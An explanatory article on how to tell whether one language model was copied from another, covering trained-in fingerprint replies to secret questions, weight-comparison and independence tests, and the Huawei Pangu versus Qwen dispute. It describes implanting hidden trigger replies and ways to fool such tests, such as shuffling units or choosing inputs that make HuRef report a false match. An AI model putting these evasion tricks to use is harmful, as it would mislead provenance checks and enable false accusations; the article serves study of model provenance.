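A watermark in the answers doesn't help if someone takes the weights, because the developer's software adds it while choosing tokens. Before releasing a model, the developer can instead give it a fingerprint by training it to give unusual replies to secret questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most unrelated models gave the chosen reply with a probability below 10%. If the probability were exactly 10% for each of ten independent questions, an unrelated model would match five or more about once in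 600 tests.

A distinctive skill can also be evidence that a model was copied. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) mentions a dispute over Llama3-V, which was suspected of being a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM. Investigators asked Llama3-V to read rare characters from ancient oracle bones, which few other models could do. Similar answers to ordinary questions are much weaker evidence, because models from different companies often reply in nearly the same way.

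### Testing whether two models share a starting point

If both weight files are available, a more reliable test is to compare the internal units at the same positions in each model. Developers start training with random weights, so chance determines which unit ends up doing which job. Unit 5 in a fine-tuned copy usually still resembles unit 5 in the original, while the same two units in models trained from separate random starts have no special connection.

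*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matched units are in the same positions. With only ten units, the probability that all ten are in the same positions by chance is about 1 in 3.6 million, and a layer of a real model has thousands. The p-values are exact whatever data the developers used, as long as the training method treats all the units alike.

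Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. None of the 141 unrelated pairs gave a comparable result. The test still identified one model as related after it had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what its original had received. It also confirmed that miqu, the leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2.

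A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the units, which doesn't change what the model does. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that uses two connected weight matrices in each layer. Both matrices have to be shuffled in the same way to keep the model working, so the test checks whether both give the same matching between the two models' units. It works across different architectures and still succeeded after the researchers retrained single blocks from scratch. Its results behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs, though they aren't exact p-values.

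Other tests compare the weights or internal signals of two models and produce a similarity score. Zhang and Goldstein report how several of them did on a public benchmark, including their own:

| Test | Accuracy | Related pairs found with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Layer-by-layer spread of weights | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein's method | 100% | 100% |

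These figures apply only when nobody is trying to cheat. *SELF* (2025) shows that someone who chooses the inputs carefully can make HuRef report a strong match between Llama 2 and an unrelated Qwen model. A company could use this trick to falsely accuse a rival.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

The layer-by-layer test in the table became known through an accusation against Huawei. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights and many expert layers. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch.

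*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures how widely the weights in each attention matrix are spread around their average, which gives one number per layer. These numbers form a curve from the first layer to the last, and the test compares the curves of two models. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Most other pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

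The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to TMTPost (2025). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but little evidence about whether it copied the weights. Open-source licences often require people who reuse code to keep such notices.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had an innovative architecture. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant rules, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

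The test's main weakness is that a correlation of 0.927 doesn't give the probability that Huawei copied anything. Zhang and Goldstein point out that most such methods produce only a similarity score, so someone still has to decide what score indicates copying. Twelve models are too few to set that threshold with confidence, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. Smooth curves can also match by accident. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 9 have a correlation of 0.96 only because both rise.

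On the other hand, the later benchmark shows that the test is usually right, and accidental matches of this kind don't explain why Pangu resembled Qwen so much more than the other models did. The result was a good reason to investigate but not enough to establish copying. A test that matches individual units across architectures would be stronger evidence, and Huawei could answer the charge most convincingly with checkpoints from the first days of training. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to build on it, so any wrongdoing would have been in hiding where the model came from.

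### Why copied training code leaves no such proof

All these tests check for something that passes from one model to another, such as weights, answers or implanted replies. Someone who copies a few lines of training code takes none of these. They start with their own random weights, so no test could find a connection between the resulting model and the original.

Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, code and dataset but different random starts and data orders. Their tests for whether models were trained independently gave p-values scattered between about 0.03 and 0.93, as expected for unrelated models. Since the tests can't detect that an entire training setup was copied, they won't detect five copied lines of it. They also treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because its weights aren't derived from the teacher's.

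Future tests might be able to tell from the weights which optimiser a developer used, but that wouldn't rule out independent discovery. To prove theft, a company needs evidence of what people did, such as download logs, messages or a former employee's notes. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting different false details in each copy of a document. A detail that turns up in a rival's files can reveal which copy leaked. This doesn't work if the rival has rewritten the idea in its own code.
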